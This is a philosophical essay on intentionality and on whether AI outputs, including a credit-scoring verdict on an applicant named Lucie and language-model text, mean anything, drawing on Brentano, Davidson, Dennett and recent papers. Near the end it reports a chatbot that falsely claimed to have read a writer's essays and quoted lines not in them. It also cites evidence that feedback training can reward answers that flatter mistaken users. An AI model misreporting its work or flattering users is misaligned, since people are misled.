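# Intentionality and the interpretation of AI outputs when the thinking behind them is alien

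## What does it mean for an output to be about something?

Intentionality is the property of being about something, or directed at something. Speaks observes in *Intentionality* (2007) that the nearest English synonym is "aboutness". Beliefs, sentences, maps and films all have it. Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* (1987) that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything.

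AI systems now write essays and code, score loan applicants and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The processing behind these outputs may be quite unlike human thought. People need to know whether an output is about anything, and if so what, before they can rely on it, argue with it or correct it. Philosophers worked on both questions long before these systems existed, often by asking how anyone could understand a complete stranger, and much of the vocabulary for discussing the questions comes from them.

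In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book that applies the philosophy of meaning to AI, Cappelen and Dever imagine a credit-scoring system that assesses a woman called Lucie and returns the number 550. In their follow-up essay, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), the output is the sentence "Lucie is high risk". The sentence looks much easier to understand than the number, but whether it is depends on several distinctions.

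### Brentano and directedness

The modern discussion goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who in 1874 revived the medieval term "intentional" to describe mental phenomena. He thought that every mental phenomenon has a "direction toward an object", as love is directed at what is loved and judgment at what is affirmed or denied, and that no physical phenomenon has this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* divides his view into three theses: that mental states are directed at things other than themselves, that these things have a peculiar status Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and that intentionality is the mark of the mental, meaning that all mental states have it and nothing else does.

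Brentano pointed out in 1911 that a person who is thinking must exist, but the object of the thought need not. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example, whereas kissing requires two people who exist. Many machine outputs are also about things that don't exist. When a chatbot cites a court case that never took place, a lawyer who goes looking for the case still knows what to look for. So an interpreter cannot always find out what an output is about by tracing it to an object in the world.

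Brentano's claim that only minds have intentionality bears most directly on AI. If it is right, the outputs of a system without a mind are about something only because the people who use it treat them that way. Many philosophers who hold that everything is physical think the claim is wrong, and have tried to show how aboutness could arise from ordinary physical facts. One proposal starts with instruments such as thermometers, in which the mercury carries information about the temperature because its height varies lawfully with it. But anything that has content in the full sense can be wrong, as a shout of "fire" is when nothing is burning. It is hard to see how a lawful correlation alone allows for this, since smoke that occurs only with fire cannot indicate fire falsely.

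Intentionality in this sense has little to do with intending. Tim Crane explains in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) that intentions are only one kind of intentional state. Just as anyone who intends must intend something, anyone who hopes must hope for something. A worry that the oven is still on is about the oven, even if the person worrying isn't planning to do anything. In Lucie's case, one can ask what the printed sentence is about without first deciding whether the system meant to print it.

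### Contents and attitudes

The content of a thought, sentence or output is what it represents. "It is raining" and the French "il pleut" have the same content. Philosophers usually call content that can be true or false a proposition, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition. For example, if one person believes that a train will be late, another fears that it will, and a third wants it to be, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition.

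Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that understanding an AI system requires knowing its attitudes as well as its contents. A system might represent that lenders often refuse members of a certain group. This could be a belief or a goal, and a regulator would treat the two very differently. Knowing which concepts are active is not enough either, since "kill" and "humans" occur both in an order to kill humans and in an order not to.

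Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows how the same words can serve as instructions or as a record. A shopper uses the list to decide what to buy, while a detective following the shopper writes an identical list to record what goes in the bag. If the list includes eggs but the bag has none, the shopper should get eggs and the detective should cross them off the list. "Lucie is high risk" could also be either a record or an instruction. As a record, it is mistaken if Lucie poses no unusual risk. As an instruction to a loan officer to turn her down, it is neither true nor false, and what matters is whether the officer carries it out.

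The words "belief" and "desire" are loaded when applied to a machine, because many people think they require a mind. Chalmers suggests weaker counterparts that need not require one. For example, a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70, and we can say this without claiming that it has an inner life.

### Where aboutness comes from

A shopping list that says "eggs" is about eggs because a person wrote it that way and people can read it. Philosophers call this derived intentionality, which a thing has only because someone uses or interprets it. The shopper's wish for eggs seems not to get its aboutness from anyone, so it counts as original intentionality. John Searle holds that computers, like the list, have only derived intentionality. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between the two kinds because natural selection produced human intentionality,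 which makes it derived too. The dispute is less decisive for AI outputs than it looks, because road signs and novels are clear cases of derived intentionality and are still meaningful.

Whichever side is right, something makes words mean what they do, and metasemantics is the theory of what that is. It is a semantic fact that the name "Aristotle" refers to a certain Greek philosopher, and a metasemantic theory explains which further facts make this so. Saul Kripke held that a causal chain of uses connects the name to Aristotle, while a rival theory appeals to the descriptions that speakers associate with the name. Paul Grice explained the meaning of whole utterances by the speaker's intention to communicate, and others explain it by the conventions of a community. Speakers seldom need to know which theory is correct. As Cappelen and Dever point out, people understand the remark that Aristotle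 was fond of dogs without researching the history of his name. Metasemantics becomes useful when ordinary understanding is difficult.

If meaning comes from a speaker's intentions and a credit-scoring system has none, then either its output means nothing or the intentions that count belong to someone else, perhaps the programmers. Another possibility is that machine outputs get their meaning from a source that plays no part in human language. But not every proposed source is plausible. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. The rock has no beliefs and takes part in no conventions, but its owner replies that these are human standards, and that rocks get their meanings from the position of their quartz crystals. The reply fails, at least if contents are truth conditions, because nothing about the crystals could explain why the rock's message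 would be true in some circumstances and false in others. Anyone who proposes an unfamiliar source of meaning for AI needs to give an explanation of that kind.

### Three questions about Lucie

Does the printed sentence mean anything at all? Cappelen and Dever contrast a sentence, which has a content, with a sock, which has none, and it is not obvious on which side the printout falls. (Over the text of language models this question has become a large dispute in its own right.)

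Even if the output means something, it might not mean what the English sentence means. Imagine that the network only computes a number for each applicant, and that a programmer has added code to print "is high risk" whenever the number passes a threshold. The programmer could have made it print "is a goose" instead, and the network would have sorted applicants exactly as before. So the words alone do not show which category the network has picked out. Cappelen and Dever make the more general point that it takes a controversial argument in metasemantics to conclude, from the fact that a system prints these words, that its output means that Lucie is high risk.

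The lender's use of the label seems to be enough to give it its English meaning, much as a committee can decide what a flag stands for. But the sentence is then a claim by the lender, and it remains open whether the network sorts people by risk or by something else that happened to go along with risk in the past.

A further question is what the system aims to detect. Cappelen and Dever distinguish a system that detects defaults from one that detects costly defaults. Two such detectors might agree about most applicants but disagree about someone likely to miss the last payment on a small loan, where the lender would lose almost nothing. Classifying that applicant as safe is an error if the system aims to detect defaults, but not if it aims to detect only costly ones. The label does not show which aim the system has, and a record of past successes may not either. The people who built the system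 may also have wanted one kind of detector and trained the other.

### The output, the behaviour and the machinery

Lucie's system has one narrow job, but the AI systems that most people now deal with are language models, which use neural networks to produce text. A language model takes the text so far, split into words and pieces of words, and computes a probability for each piece that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again. The probabilities depend on a huge number of numerical settings, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, at first so that the model gives more probability to the pieces that come next in an enormous body of human writing, and later, in most systems, so that it produces more of the answers that people or automatic graders score highly. If a language model wrote "Lucie is high risk", the words would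 come from patterns in how people have used them. This would give the output a connection to English that a label attached by a programmer lacks, though that connection may or may not be enough for meaning.

An interpreter can study the output by itself, here one sentence about one applicant. An interpreter can also study the system's wider behaviour, including what it prints for ten thousand other people and whether its verdict on Lucie changes when her income goes up or her postcode changes. Finally, an interpreter can study the internal processing, which is the network's activity between input and output. Chalmers calls work on inputs and outputs behavioural interpretability, and work on internal mechanisms mechanistic interpretability. He also suggests that a network's standing beliefs, like a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, would be in the weights, and that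 its passing judgements would be in the activations, which are the network's momentary states.

These sources of evidence can differ a lot in quality. An interpreter learns almost nothing about what the system is aiming at from one printout but may learn a good deal from ten thousand.

### Alien thinking and alien content

Alien cognition is internal processing that reaches its results in ways humans do not, but the results need not be alien too. A pocket calculator multiplies 17 by 24 with binary circuits and a schoolchild does it with a pencil and carried digits, and both get 408. Cappelen and Dever argue that very different kinds of things can produce outputs with the same content. Much practical AI depends on their being right. For example, a doctor can use a diagnostic system only if its output means that the tumour is malignant in the doctor's sense of the word, however the system produced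 it.

Familiar words could also have strange content. Lucie's system might print "high risk" for a class of applicants that cuts across insolvency, dishonesty, bad luck and every other category that English can describe. Content is alien in the strict sense if no existing human language can express it, however long the description. An undiscovered disease is different, because although it has no name, doctors can describe it once they find it. Cappelen and Dever raise a more extreme possibility about GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its sentences have the grammar of English, but if they mean anything, they could in principle express something with no truth conditions, such as a complicated constraint on probabilities.

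Cappelen and Dever assert a slightly different independence, between alien content and alien metasemantics (an alien source of meaning). Perhaps the way Common Crawl, a web archive that supplied training text, extracts text from websites fixes the meaning of GPT-3's "snow is white". That would be a very odd source of meaning, but the sentence might still mean that snow is white. A source of meaning can lie wholly outside a system, so it is not the same thing as the processing within. The calculator suggests that processing, too, can vary while content stays the same. On some theories, however, a state's content depends on its whole role in a system's reasoning, and if they are right, a strange enough way of reasoning would change the content as well.

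### Starting from scratch

If the interpreter of Lucie's system cannot take its English at face value, the task is much like understanding a stranger who speaks an unknown language. Radical interpretation is the task of working out such a stranger's meanings, beliefs and desires with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of the person. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a rabbit run past just as a speaker of an unknown language calls out "Gavagai!", and who tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit!" Donald Davidson gave radical interpretation its name in 1973. A year later, David Lewis restated the problem as working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the facts about Karl as a physical system. Chalmers notes that Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on, while Lewis's may use any physical fact, including facts about the inside of Karl's head.

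The problem is hard because the interpreter has to work out two unknowns from a single piece of evidence. The speaker calls "Gavagai!" partly because of what the word means and partly because of what the speaker believes is there. An interpreter who knew one could work out the other, but at the start the interpreter knows neither. The same problem arises if the credit-scoring system prints "high risk" for a hundred people who all go on to repay without difficulty. The system may have been wrong about them, or "high risk" may not mean what it appears to mean.

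Davidson's solution is the principle of charity, which requires an interpreter to assume that the speaker is largely rational and largely right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides this principle into two assumptions. Coherence assumes that the speaker reasons logically. Correspondence assumes that the speaker believes what the interpreter would believe in the same position, especially about things in plain view, such as passing rabbits. Once the beliefs are provisionally settled, the interpreter can work out what the speaker's words mean.

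The name "charity" is slightly misleading, because the principle does not depend on goodwill. Davidson held that a creature must be largely rational to have thoughts or a language at all, so if an interpreter cannot find enough consistency, there is nothing to interpret. The principle does allow for mistakes by the speaker. If what the interpreter knows of the speaker's history makes a false belief more reasonable to attribute than a true one, the interpreter should attribute the false one.

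### Legibility and the two senses of "must"

An output is recognisable when an observer can tell that it has some content or purpose, and legible when an observer can tell what that content or purpose is. Archaeologists agree that the Linear A tablets of Bronze Age Crete carry writing, but nobody has deciphered it, so the tablets are recognisable but mostly not legible. Cappelen and Dever describe how the same could happen with an AI. People might see that it was sorting objects intelligently into categories, but find that none of their own categories matched. By contrast, "Lucie is high risk" looks legible because it is in English, and a loan officer may well act on it before anyone has checked whether the network's category is the one the words suggest.

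The question of whether AI outputs must be legible is ambiguous, because "must" can express necessity or obligation. "A triangle must have three sides" is a claim about what is possible, while "A contract must be readable" is a demand, which would be pointless if unreadable contracts could not exist. Whether a meaningful output is necessarily intelligible to humans is a question for the theory of meaning. Davidson, for one, argued that no language could be wholly untranslatable. Whether designers ought to keep outputs intelligible is a question about safety, fairness and cost. European data protection law already requires roughly this. Cappelen and Dever cite its provision that people subject to automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic" involved, which Lucie might well want to invoke.

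Knowing whether humans could, in principle, understand every meaningful output would not settle whether to demand intelligible ones. Even if they could understand all of them, some might take years, and Lucie needs an answer before the house is sold to someone else. If some are beyond human understanding, designers still have to decide whether to build the systems that produce them.

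## Do the outputs of a language model mean anything?

An output can be legible only if it means something, and some philosophers and linguists deny that a language model's text means anything. On their view, when a chatbot writes "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the user sees a string of characters that resembles an English sentence but is not about Madrid. Their opponents think the sentence means what it always means. The disagreement is more about what it takes for words to have meaning than about how the models work.

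### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that the words a language model produces mean nothing. They reason that words mean something on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models do not have intentions of the right kind.

For the first premise, suppose that Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The word "bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment, and its sound doesn't determine which. Sita thinks the object in the window is the animal, but everyone around her can see that it is the sports equipment. They take her to mean the equipment, and on that reading her remark is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she has said something false. If so, what she said depends on what she had in mind, even though all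 her listeners took her to mean something else.

Many other expressions leave similar gaps. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. If a model prints these sentences with no intention behind them, there is no fact about which of these things it has said.

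Hattiangadi and Schoubye use the word "boot" to extend the point from ambiguous words to all words. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car's storage space in Britain, so Sita's intention determines which variety of English she is speaking. The same marks could belong to any number of possible languages, each with its own conventions, and something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. Intentions have limits, since Sita can't use the sentence in Toronto to talk about a car if she has every reason to think her listeners will misunderstand. But they argue that without any intention, a word does not belong to a particular language.

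Few speakers think about conventions when they talk, and small children talk well without the concept of a convention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes, which a speaker need not be able to report. Suppose, for example, that Sita has two concepts that go with the word "bat". She intends the animal if a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say the word.

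Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even this much. Software gives each token, or piece of text, a number before the model processes it, so "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Engineers can train the same type of network on amino acids or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors indicates that they stand for words. Since training rewards the model for predicting tokens, any implicit intention it has is an intention to predict the next one. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes, but they think a model has memories only of sequences of tokens, not of trains or places.

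The claim about "bat" is the weakest step here. It is true of the vector with which the processing starts, but a modern language model recomputes each vector in the light of the surrounding text. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain this with the word "racket". Training pushes the vectors for some occurrences towards words like "tennis" and "serve", and the vectors for others towards "din" and "banging", and they cite evidence that models do separate the senses of a word. This doesn't refute the second premise, because a vector could separate the two senses without being about either kind of thing. But it removes one reason for accepting the premise. (Interpretivists, who think that to have intentions is to be well interpreted as having them, would reject the premise more directly.)

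### Useful text without meaning

People learn a lot from the outputs of language models, which is puzzling if the outputs are meaningless. Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to explain this. An ant crawling over sand accidentally leaves a trail in the shape of "A bat is stuck in the window." If Sita comes across the trail, she will probably read it automatically, even if she knows how it got there. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning, and think that people read chatbot outputs in the same way.

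Pretending that a chatbot's outputs have meaning is often useful. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot prints, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." The user will assume that "bat" means the animal, because only that reading is relevant to the question, and will learn something true. Reading it as sports equipment would be unhelpful, but it would not strictly be a misunderstanding, because there is no correct reading.

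The ant's trail is a fluke, but chatbots produce sentences that are true in English far too often for that to be a fluke too, so something must connect their outputs to English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the connection is only statistical. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its writings had the same statistical patterns as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same text. They conclude that the patterns, not the meanings, drive the output.

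This thought experiment targets a comparison that Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald drew in 2024 between language models and photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the photocopy is meaningful, but only because the machine preserves what Carson wrote, whereas a language model composes new text. That difference is real, but the imaginary community is less persuasive. A photocopier would also print the same marks if the original were in the other language, and the copy of *Silent Spring* is still in English, so a machine can produce meaningful text even if it is insensitive to meaning.

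### The Chinese room and the octopus

Searle reached a related conclusion in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book and passes back the shapes it prescribes, which are excellent answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position because it also only manipulates symbols. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, quotes Searle's conclusion that "no program, by itself, is sufficient for intentionality".

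A common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance of Chinese does not show that the whole system understands nothing. But even if Searle is right about understanding, the answers may still mean something. Someone outside who reads Chinese can learn from them and would naturally say that they are in Chinese. Whoever wrote the rules presumably knew the language. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence about whether the man understands Chinese than about whether the answers mean anything.

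In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer argument about contact with the world. In their thought experiment, two English speakers exchange messages through an underwater cable, and a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in. The octopus knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict one speaker's replies with great accuracy. But it has never observed the things they talk about, so it could not pick out what a word refers to from a set of objects. Bender and Koller conclude that "learning meaning requires more than form", where form is the words themselves and the patterns they make. They think a model trained only on text is in the same position as the octopus.

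In *Going Whole Hog*, a defence of the view that ChatGPT has a mind, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply that hardly any human speaker could meet this standard. They point out that they have never been to the Tianzi mountains in China but can still talk and ask questions about them. Nobody needs to have met Plato to refer to him, either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can use names in this way, and say that their own argument does not depend on a lack of contact.

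Cappelen and Dever also object to Bender and Koller's method. They think the billions of exchanges in which ChatGPT has seemed to users to understand their questions outweigh anyone's reaction to a strange story about an octopus. They treat it as a datum that ChatGPT can say that Paris is the capital of France, and think theories of meaning have to fit it. This is less convincing than their point about mountains. Users would have much the same experience if they were supplying the meaning themselves, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye believe, so we can't use that experience to decide which side is right.

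### Words with a history

The most direct answer to the octopus argument is externalism, the view that what words mean depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this view to language models. In an example adapted from the paper, a student who has never heard of the mathematician Peano reads on an unreliable web page that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which was actually proved by Gödel. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, even though her only belief about him is wrong and she couldn't tell him apart from anyone else. She can refer to him because she got the name from a community that uses it for him.

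Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer in the same way, because it is trained on "forms with particular histories of meaningful use" rather than on bare form. If the model is part of a linguistic community that uses "Peano" for Peano, its uses of the name refer to him too.

Kripke, whose work inspired much of this tradition, thought that someone who receives a name must also intend to use it with the same reference as the person who passed it on. A person who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words, and amounts to a general intention to be part of a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have such an intention, but they see none that models can't. Hattiangadi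 and Schoubye answer that a general intention might settle which language someone is speaking, but not which kind of bat they mean when they say there is one in the window.

Kripke's aardvark example may prove less than he thought. It shows that a new intention can break a word's link with its past, but not that an intention is necessary to preserve the link. A model with no intentions can't break the link in this way.

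Søgaard thinks that history alone is too permissive a criterion. A model could train on a vast library and learn only that capital letters often follow full stops. Its training would connect it to the same authors as any other model, so if that connection were enough, it would understand language as well as other models do, which is absurd. However, this objection is about understanding, and someone could hold that a word keeps its reference in a very bad model's output without holding that the model understands it.

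### Externalism without the human parts

In their earlier book, Cappelen and Dever also look for meaning outside the machine. They compare meaning to the value of a banknote, which depends on how people use the note and can't be discovered by examining the threads in the paper. But they think existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human habits. In Kripke's account, a name begins with a kind of baptism and then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to preserve its reference. SmartCredit, the imaginary system that assesses Lucie, never points at anything to name it and has no intention to use a term as others do.

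They remove the specifically human details from such a theory and keep enough to explain something. For SmartCredit, they suggest that training plays the role of a baptism. Programmers collect old cases and label each one "high risk" or "low risk". The system scores well when its output matches the label, and training adjusts its weights to raise the score. After enough rounds, on their view, its output is about high risk because the programmers trained it to match that label.

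Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels thousands of cases and wrongly marks three people "high risk". If the output "high risk" means whatever property the cases with that label share, it may mean something like "high risk, or one of those three people". If it means the property Pat intended to mark, it means high risk, and the three labels are just mistakes. The second option brings intentions back into the theory, though they are Pat's and not the machine's. Given such a choice, Cappelen and Dever prefer the theory on which human interpreters know the most.

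Names need a different account. Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can use a name to refer to the dominant source of the information it received under that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has learned under that name, then a model that tells an applicant called Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a serious problem for a rule based only on training. One repair would be to consider the prompt as well, since the name here came from the applicant's own file.

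### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić describe the whole dispute as a choice between three claims that cannot all be true:

- Chatbot text is meaningful.
- Text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of humans too. Cappelen and Dever, who now regard ChatGPT as a full linguistic and cognitive agent, reject the third.

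Their main evidence is that people often say things they don't intend. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" by mistake. Even if everyone can tell it was a slip, the contestant would lose the point, because the sentence is about rats and is false. Or suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but mistakenly sends it to a nurse, who then gives a patient a test. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to reply that the message had no meaning.

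According to Stone and Stojnić, a sound is a particular word because of the process that selected it. Speakers store words in a mental vocabulary, and each entry has a history that runs through other speakers back to whoever coined the word. Selection is quick, unconscious and prone to error, so a speaker may say "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". Stone and Stojnić argue that language models also select items they acquired from human text, whereas the wind and the waves do not. An English word produced by such a system has its usual English meaning. Similarly, a chess program's moves are chess moves even though the program has no intention of following the rules.

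This account also handles Sita's bat. Sita selected the word for the animal, so she said something false, whatever her listeners thought. The two sides agree about the case, and their explanations differ but are fairly close. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is just a link between an inner concept and the word it produces. The two sides still disagree about whether the inner state must already be about bats or need only go with a certain word of English.

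A quiz contestant who says "rats" by accident still intends to speak English and has thoughts about animals. Such slips show that a speaker doesn't need a separate intention for each word, but not that words can have meaning when their producer has never had any intentions. To show that, Stone and Stojnić have to rely on the history of the words, as Mandelkern and Linzen do.

Stone and Stojnić also have an argument about pronouns. People find it odd to hear "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her". They think the speaker has wrongly called Reagan "her", although the sentence would make perfect sense if "her" referred to Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić argue that listeners could easily settle on Thatcher if speakers' intentions determined what pronouns refer to. They infer that rules of language determine it instead. But some sentences have more than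 one structure. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", Liz may be poking Phil because of what he did, or poking Stanley as well. The rules determine who "him" refers to in each structure, but something still has to determine which structure a model has produced, and the rules are less help with that.

Stone and Stojnić call meaning a low bar because a sentence can be meaningful even if the chatbot doesn't mean anything by it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT for help choosing some of her essays. It wrote, "I am actually reading them—every word", and quoted lines that were not in them. The obvious criticism is that what ChatGPT wrote was false, and it could be false only if it meant something. Those who think the text was meaningless can say instead that it tends to give readers false beliefs, but this is a roundabout way to describe what looks like a plain falsehood.

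### What training is for

Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the deeper worry about externalism that most effects do not represent their causes, so it is not enough for a model's vectors to have a source in the world. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask what else could connect the vectors to the world. The name recalls the older "symbol grounding problem" about classical AI programs, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several things called grounding, and argue that the important one here is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it represents.

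One answer, which philosophers call teleological, appeals to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped creatures with hearts survive. A heart that stops pumping has therefore failed at its function. Similarly, an animal's inner state might represent a predator because states of that kind helped its ancestors by tracking predators. If a shadow triggers that state, the animal has made a mistake. The simple correlation between a thermometer and the temperature did not allow for mistakes.

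Training could play the role of natural selection. If it preserves certain internal states because they help a model get facts right, those states may have the function of tracking the facts. But a model's first training only rewards it for predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on later training, in which people rate the model's answers. They think this can give the model's representations the causal history they need to have meaning of their own. In their view, cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for such meaning.

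*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses an account that allows for referential grounding in limited domains even without human feedback, but leaves open whether any model understands language. The paper asks what this grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would be quite useful to someone trying to interpret an output, because an output can be about something even if the system that produced it does not understand it.

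A more pressing difficulty is that human feedback rewards pleasing answers as well as accurate ones. Stone and Stojnić cite research in which non-expert raters often preferred answers that convincingly supported a mistaken user. Training on such ratings might give an internal state the function of pleasing people, or a mixture of functions, which would make it unclear what the state represents.

### Swampman and identical copies

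Theories based on history face an objection that draws on a story Davidson told in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact physical duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original, but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If thoughts get their content from evolutionary history, Swampman has no thoughts with content. Eklund writes in *AI and Alien Languages* that this consequence is arguably unwanted. Davidson, however, accepted that Swampman would have no thoughts and mean nothing by its words.

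The same objection applies to theories that rely on the history of words. Suppose random faults on a hard drive wrote exactly the weights of a trained model. The resulting model would produce the same sentences as the original, but its words would have no history, so according to these theories, they would mean nothing. This will never happen, but as Eklund points out, a general theory of meaning has to be right about merely possible cases too.

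Søgaard describes a version that is closer to practice. A developer trains a model further with human feedback, but the model is already so good that no weights change. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, as he reads it, the model's words refer only after this training, even though the model is identical before and after. He finds it absurd that, if people copied both models and shared them online, some copies would have meaningful outputs and other, identical copies wouldn't.

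Søgaard's example may not trouble externalists much, since a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. But if the example is possible, interpreters could not tell from a model's outputs, or even its weights, whether the outputs mean anything. They would also have to know where the weights came from.

One could also treat Swampman and machines differently. Eklund suggests that Swampman seems to have thoughts because it is so similar to us. AI systems are less similar, and we may talk as if they had contents only because doing so is useful. So someone who is sure that Swampman can think could still doubt that a machine's words mean anything.

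### What "Lucie is high risk" would mean

Suppose a language model is given Lucie's application and writes "Lucie is high risk". If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the sentence means nothing, and the loan officer who acts on it supplies the meaning. A cruder system that prints a programmer's label might produce a meaningful sentence, because somebody with intentions chose the words, whereas nobody chose the language model's words in that way. Stone and Stojnić mention a standard explanation of this kind for a bank's form letters: their meaning comes from the people who designed the system.

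For Mandelkern and Linzen, "high risk" in the model's output refers to whatever English speakers use it for, if the model belongs to their community. "Lucie" can refer to Lucie because the name came from her application. Stone and Stojnić would count the output as an ordinary English sentence, true if Lucie is high risk and false otherwise.

On these two views, a model's outputs are almost automatically legible. Its words get their meanings from English, so anyone who reads English can tell what a sentence means, however alien the processing behind it. This applies only to outputs in a human language, and would not extend to a code that machines had developed among themselves or to content that English cannot express.

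On Cappelen and Dever's account of SmartCredit, and on the teleological view, the English wording of an output is good but not conclusive evidence of what it means. Suppose the people labelled "high risk" in the training data were those the bank had turned down, whether or not they would have repaid. The system's output might then mean that Lucie resembles people the bank used to turn down. An interpreter would have to examine the training data as well as the sentence to find this out.

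A loan officer may know exactly what "Lucie is high risk" means and still learn little about the model that wrote it. The model may have been assessing Lucie's finances, producing what it had learned that lenders like to read, or just continuing the text in the most likely way.

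## Can purpose be read from behaviour alone?

One sentence about Lucie reveals little about what the lender's system is aiming at, but a game of chess against a computer reveals more. After a few dozen moves, most players would say the computer is trying to win, even if they know nothing about its program. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) used the chess computer to explain how people reach such conclusions and when the method is likely to work.

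### Three ways to predict a chess computer

An opponent could try to predict the computer's next move from the state of its parts and the laws of nature, by following the electricity through its circuits. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation in time. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example when they predict that a computer will do nothing because it isn't plugged in.

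An opponent who takes the design stance ignores the physics and assumes that every part works as designed. Someone who had the program could work out its reply to any move by following its instructions. People take the same stance towards simpler things, as when they strike a match and expect it to light.

Even in 1971, the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was the intentional stance, which treats the computer as an agent with beliefs and desires and predicts that it will do whatever is rational. The opponent assumes that the computer wants checkmate and has information about where the pieces stand, then works out its best move. This prediction carries an extra risk, because a program can run exactly as its designers wrote it and still play badly.

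Dennett argued in 1971 that we can predict a chess computer's moves by attributing beliefs to it, but he did not claim that it really has them. He was happy to call them "Intentional whatnots", since the predictions would be the same. He wrote that an opponent who dislikes such talk can refuse to adopt this intentional stance, but would then lose to the computer.

He also thought the stance would work on creatures quite unlike us. Suppose travellers to a distant planet find things that move about, multiply and react to events. If natural selection has shaped these creatures, they will tend to respond to common dangers and opportunities in ways that help them survive and reproduce. The travellers can work out what harms and benefits a body of that kind, then which goals and information would serve it, and then what it will probably do next. They need only the ideas of rationality, perception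 and action, and don't have to assume that the creatures eat, sleep or share any human hope.

The travellers have to work out beliefs and desires together, which is the same problem that makes radical interpretation hard. Dennett's solution relies on the needs of living things. An AI system has no such needs, and the nearest equivalent is whatever its training rewarded, which an interpreter may not know.

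### Real patterns

A useful fiction can also produce good predictions, so an opponent's success in predicting the computer's behaviour does not show that it has a purpose. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argued that interpretations from the intentional stance can be true as well as useful, because they describe patterns that exist whether or not anyone notices them.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars. A printer then gets some of the dots wrong. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 binary digits, but it is usually shorter to send the rule and a list of exceptions. Ten digits are enough to identify any one dot, so listing nine errors would take about 90. Dennett's test is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter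 than the full list. As the errors multiply, the list of exceptions grows until using the rule is no shorter than listing every dot, and by this test the pattern is no longer there.

He applies the test to purposes with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell turns on (or stays on) if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, keeps its state if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off (or stays off). Anyone who applies this rule can predict the future of any arrangement perfectly, and nothing in the grid is hidden.

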